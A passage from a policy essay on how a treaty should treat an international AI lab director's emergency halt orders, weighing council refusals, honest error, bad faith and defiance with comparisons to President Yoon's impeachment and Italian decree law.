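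Even if nobody knows why Lodge lost, a cautious future director may still conclude that issuing a controversial order shortly before an election is risky. A clear finding by the Council in March, for or against the order, would at least have let people judge it separately from the rest of Lodge's record.

### President Yoon's removal and trials

South Korea's National Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, which suspended him from office, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025. He had lifted martial law a few hours after the Assembly voted to demand it, and the court removed him for what he had done before that vote.

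According to an English translation of the verdict, published as *SPECIAL NOTE*, the court found that no real crisis had justified martial law and that Yoon had sent soldiers and police to stop legislators from voting. Yoon argued that martial law had ended quickly and done no harm, but the court held that the grounds for impeachment existed once he imposed it. It attributed the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively, and held that this did not make his conduct less serious.

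The court accepted that Yoon must have felt responsible for overcoming what he saw as paralysis in government. But the constitution requires an actual crisis, not just a president's subjective sense of one, as Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. To remove him, the court also had to find that his violations of the law were grave and that the benefit of removal outweighed the cost, according to Won (2025) in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. All eight judges agreed that both conditions were met.

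The criminal cases against Yoon were still running in December 2026. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that a court sentenced him to life in prison in February for leading an insurrection, and that the appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027. In July the Supreme Court finalised a separate seven-year sentence for using presidential guards to obstruct investigators and for other offences, including preparing a martial law document after the event. On 4 December an appeals court reduced another sentence from 30 to 23 years. The Korea Times (2026), in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, reports that this case concerned drone flights over North Korea meant to provoke a response and create a pretext for martial law.

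The comparison is more useful for its procedure, because a laboratory director commands no troops and the heads of international organisations usually have immunity from national courts for their official acts. The Assembly accused and suspended the president, and a separate court decided the case in 111 days. Bustani's critics secured his dismissal 32 days after the motion failed, without an independent body hearing his case.

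### Honest error, bad faith and defiance

A refusal shows only that five or more states did not want the order to continue. The director may have made a reasonable mistake, lied to the council, or been right. The treaty should therefore base serious consequences for the director on their conduct, not on the vote.

An error is honest if the director had real evidence of danger and reported it truthfully. The server fault in the halted run is an example, because a model in training did reach the outside network, though for a harmless reason. A written account, due perhaps two weeks after the refusal, should be enough. It would cover what the evaluators had told the director by 2 a.m., what else the director considered, and why the halt could not wait for the council. The states could use it to improve the trigger. But the Korean ruling suggests that sincere alarm should not excuse an order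 when nothing resembling the trigger had happened.

The council may repeatedly refuse orders from a director who is honest but has poor judgment. Governments should be careful about using the number of refusals to decide whether to remove a director. If the council refuses half of a good director's orders, as in the example, the chance that it refuses four in a row is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. A rule that removed the director after four straight refusals would sometimes remove a good one, and would make any director with three straight refusals very reluctant to issue another order. Reviewing the written accounts together once a year would be slower but would show whether the mistakes have anything in common.

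A director acts in bad faith by hiding evidence that the alarm was false, halting one project to give its chips to another, or opening a network connection to create a reason for a shutdown. Backdated paperwork would be a strong sign of bad faith, so the lab should store a timestamped copy of every order and every message from the evaluators where the director cannot alter them. A majority of the council could suspend the director while an independent panel hears the case, and a deputy could hold the emergency power during the suspension. If the panel finds bad faith, the council could remove the director by a vote of two-thirds of its members. The panel would need one or two judges, since the technical experts from the sample clause might be bad at running a hearing even if they are good at reading logs.

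Suspension by a bare majority is risky because five states could use it to punish the director for a justified halt that they dislike. The deputy limits the damage by keeping the power to stop a run. The treaty could also restore the director automatically if the panel has not reported within sixty days. Careful directors would have fairly little to fear from this arrangement. If an honest director has a 2 percent chance of wrongly losing the job, a penalty of 30 means an expected loss of 0.6 units, so the order in the example is still worth issuing. Even a penalty of 200 would mean an expected loss of 4, less than the 5 that the order is worth.

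A director defies the council by keeping the machines off after the refusal or telling staff to ignore the vote. Defiance is much easier to prove than bad faith, because the council has a record of the vote and the restart has a timetable. A defiant director should lose the emergency power at once, and could be removed after a short hearing on whether they knew of the vote and disobeyed it. The same should apply to a director who obstructs the vote beforehand, for instance by cutting the delegates' link. A director should not lose the power or the job for arguing in public that the council is wrong, or for asking it to reconsider while the restart goes ahead.

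A penalty will not always stop a director from defying the council. If the director believes there is a 40 percent chance of a harm of 100 units, the expected harm is 40 units, which outweighs the combined 35 units from personal loss (30) and idle machines (5). The director who is most frightened of the model will be the hardest to deter, and might be right about the danger. The lab therefore has to make defiance ineffective by having site staff take instructions from the council's chair once the council has refused an order. If the director has found something new, the evaluators can certify it and the deputy can stop the run again.

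### When the council fails to decide

A failure to decide should not count against the director in the same way as a refusal. In the four–three split with two abstentions, more states supported the order than opposed it. Even if the halt then lapses, the vote does not show whether issuing it was a mistake.

Treating the council's silence as a refusal would also make a nervous director more hesitant to act. The 50 percent chance in the example might consist of a 20 percent chance of a refusal on the merits and a 30 percent chance that the council fails to decide. If both lead to the 30-unit penalty, the director acts only when the risk exceeds 20 percent. If only a refusal on the merits does, the expected penalty drops from 15 units to 6, and the director acts when the risk exceeds 11 percent. That is still above the 5 percent at which the states would want an order, but it is a considerable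 improvement, and the change places no burden on the council.

Drafters can blur the difference by accident. In MIRI's September draft, the Executive Council must reject a change unless a majority of those voting accept it, so a six–six tie is legally a rejection. If founders borrowed this wording and attached a confidence vote to every rejection, a tie would put the director's job at risk. Italy's 1926 law was clearer on this point, because only an express refusal ended a decree at once. Under the present *Constitution of Italy*, silence can end urgent police measures that restrict someone's liberty. The police must report these measures to the judiciary within 48 hours, and they count as revoked if judges do not ratify them within another 48. However, this rule does not penalize the officer if the judges stay silent.

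Supporters of automatic lapse reply that if the director only borrowed the states' authority, failing to win five votes is a failure to do the job, and a director who faces no consequences for it may stop trying to persuade anyone. They are partly right, because a director who expects to lose might prefer no vote at all. With only three sure supporters, the director could ask friendly states to stay away so that the meeting lacks a quorum. The halt would then lapse or continue, depending on the rule, without a refusal on the record.

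The treaty can deal with this by requiring the written account whenever an order ends without confirmation, even if the council never voted. It should also treat withholding evidence or discouraging attendance as misconduct in its own right. If the council failed to decide because the director sent the full report two days late, it has a reason to investigate the delay. If the report arrived on time and two governments left it unread, those governments should give the other members the account.
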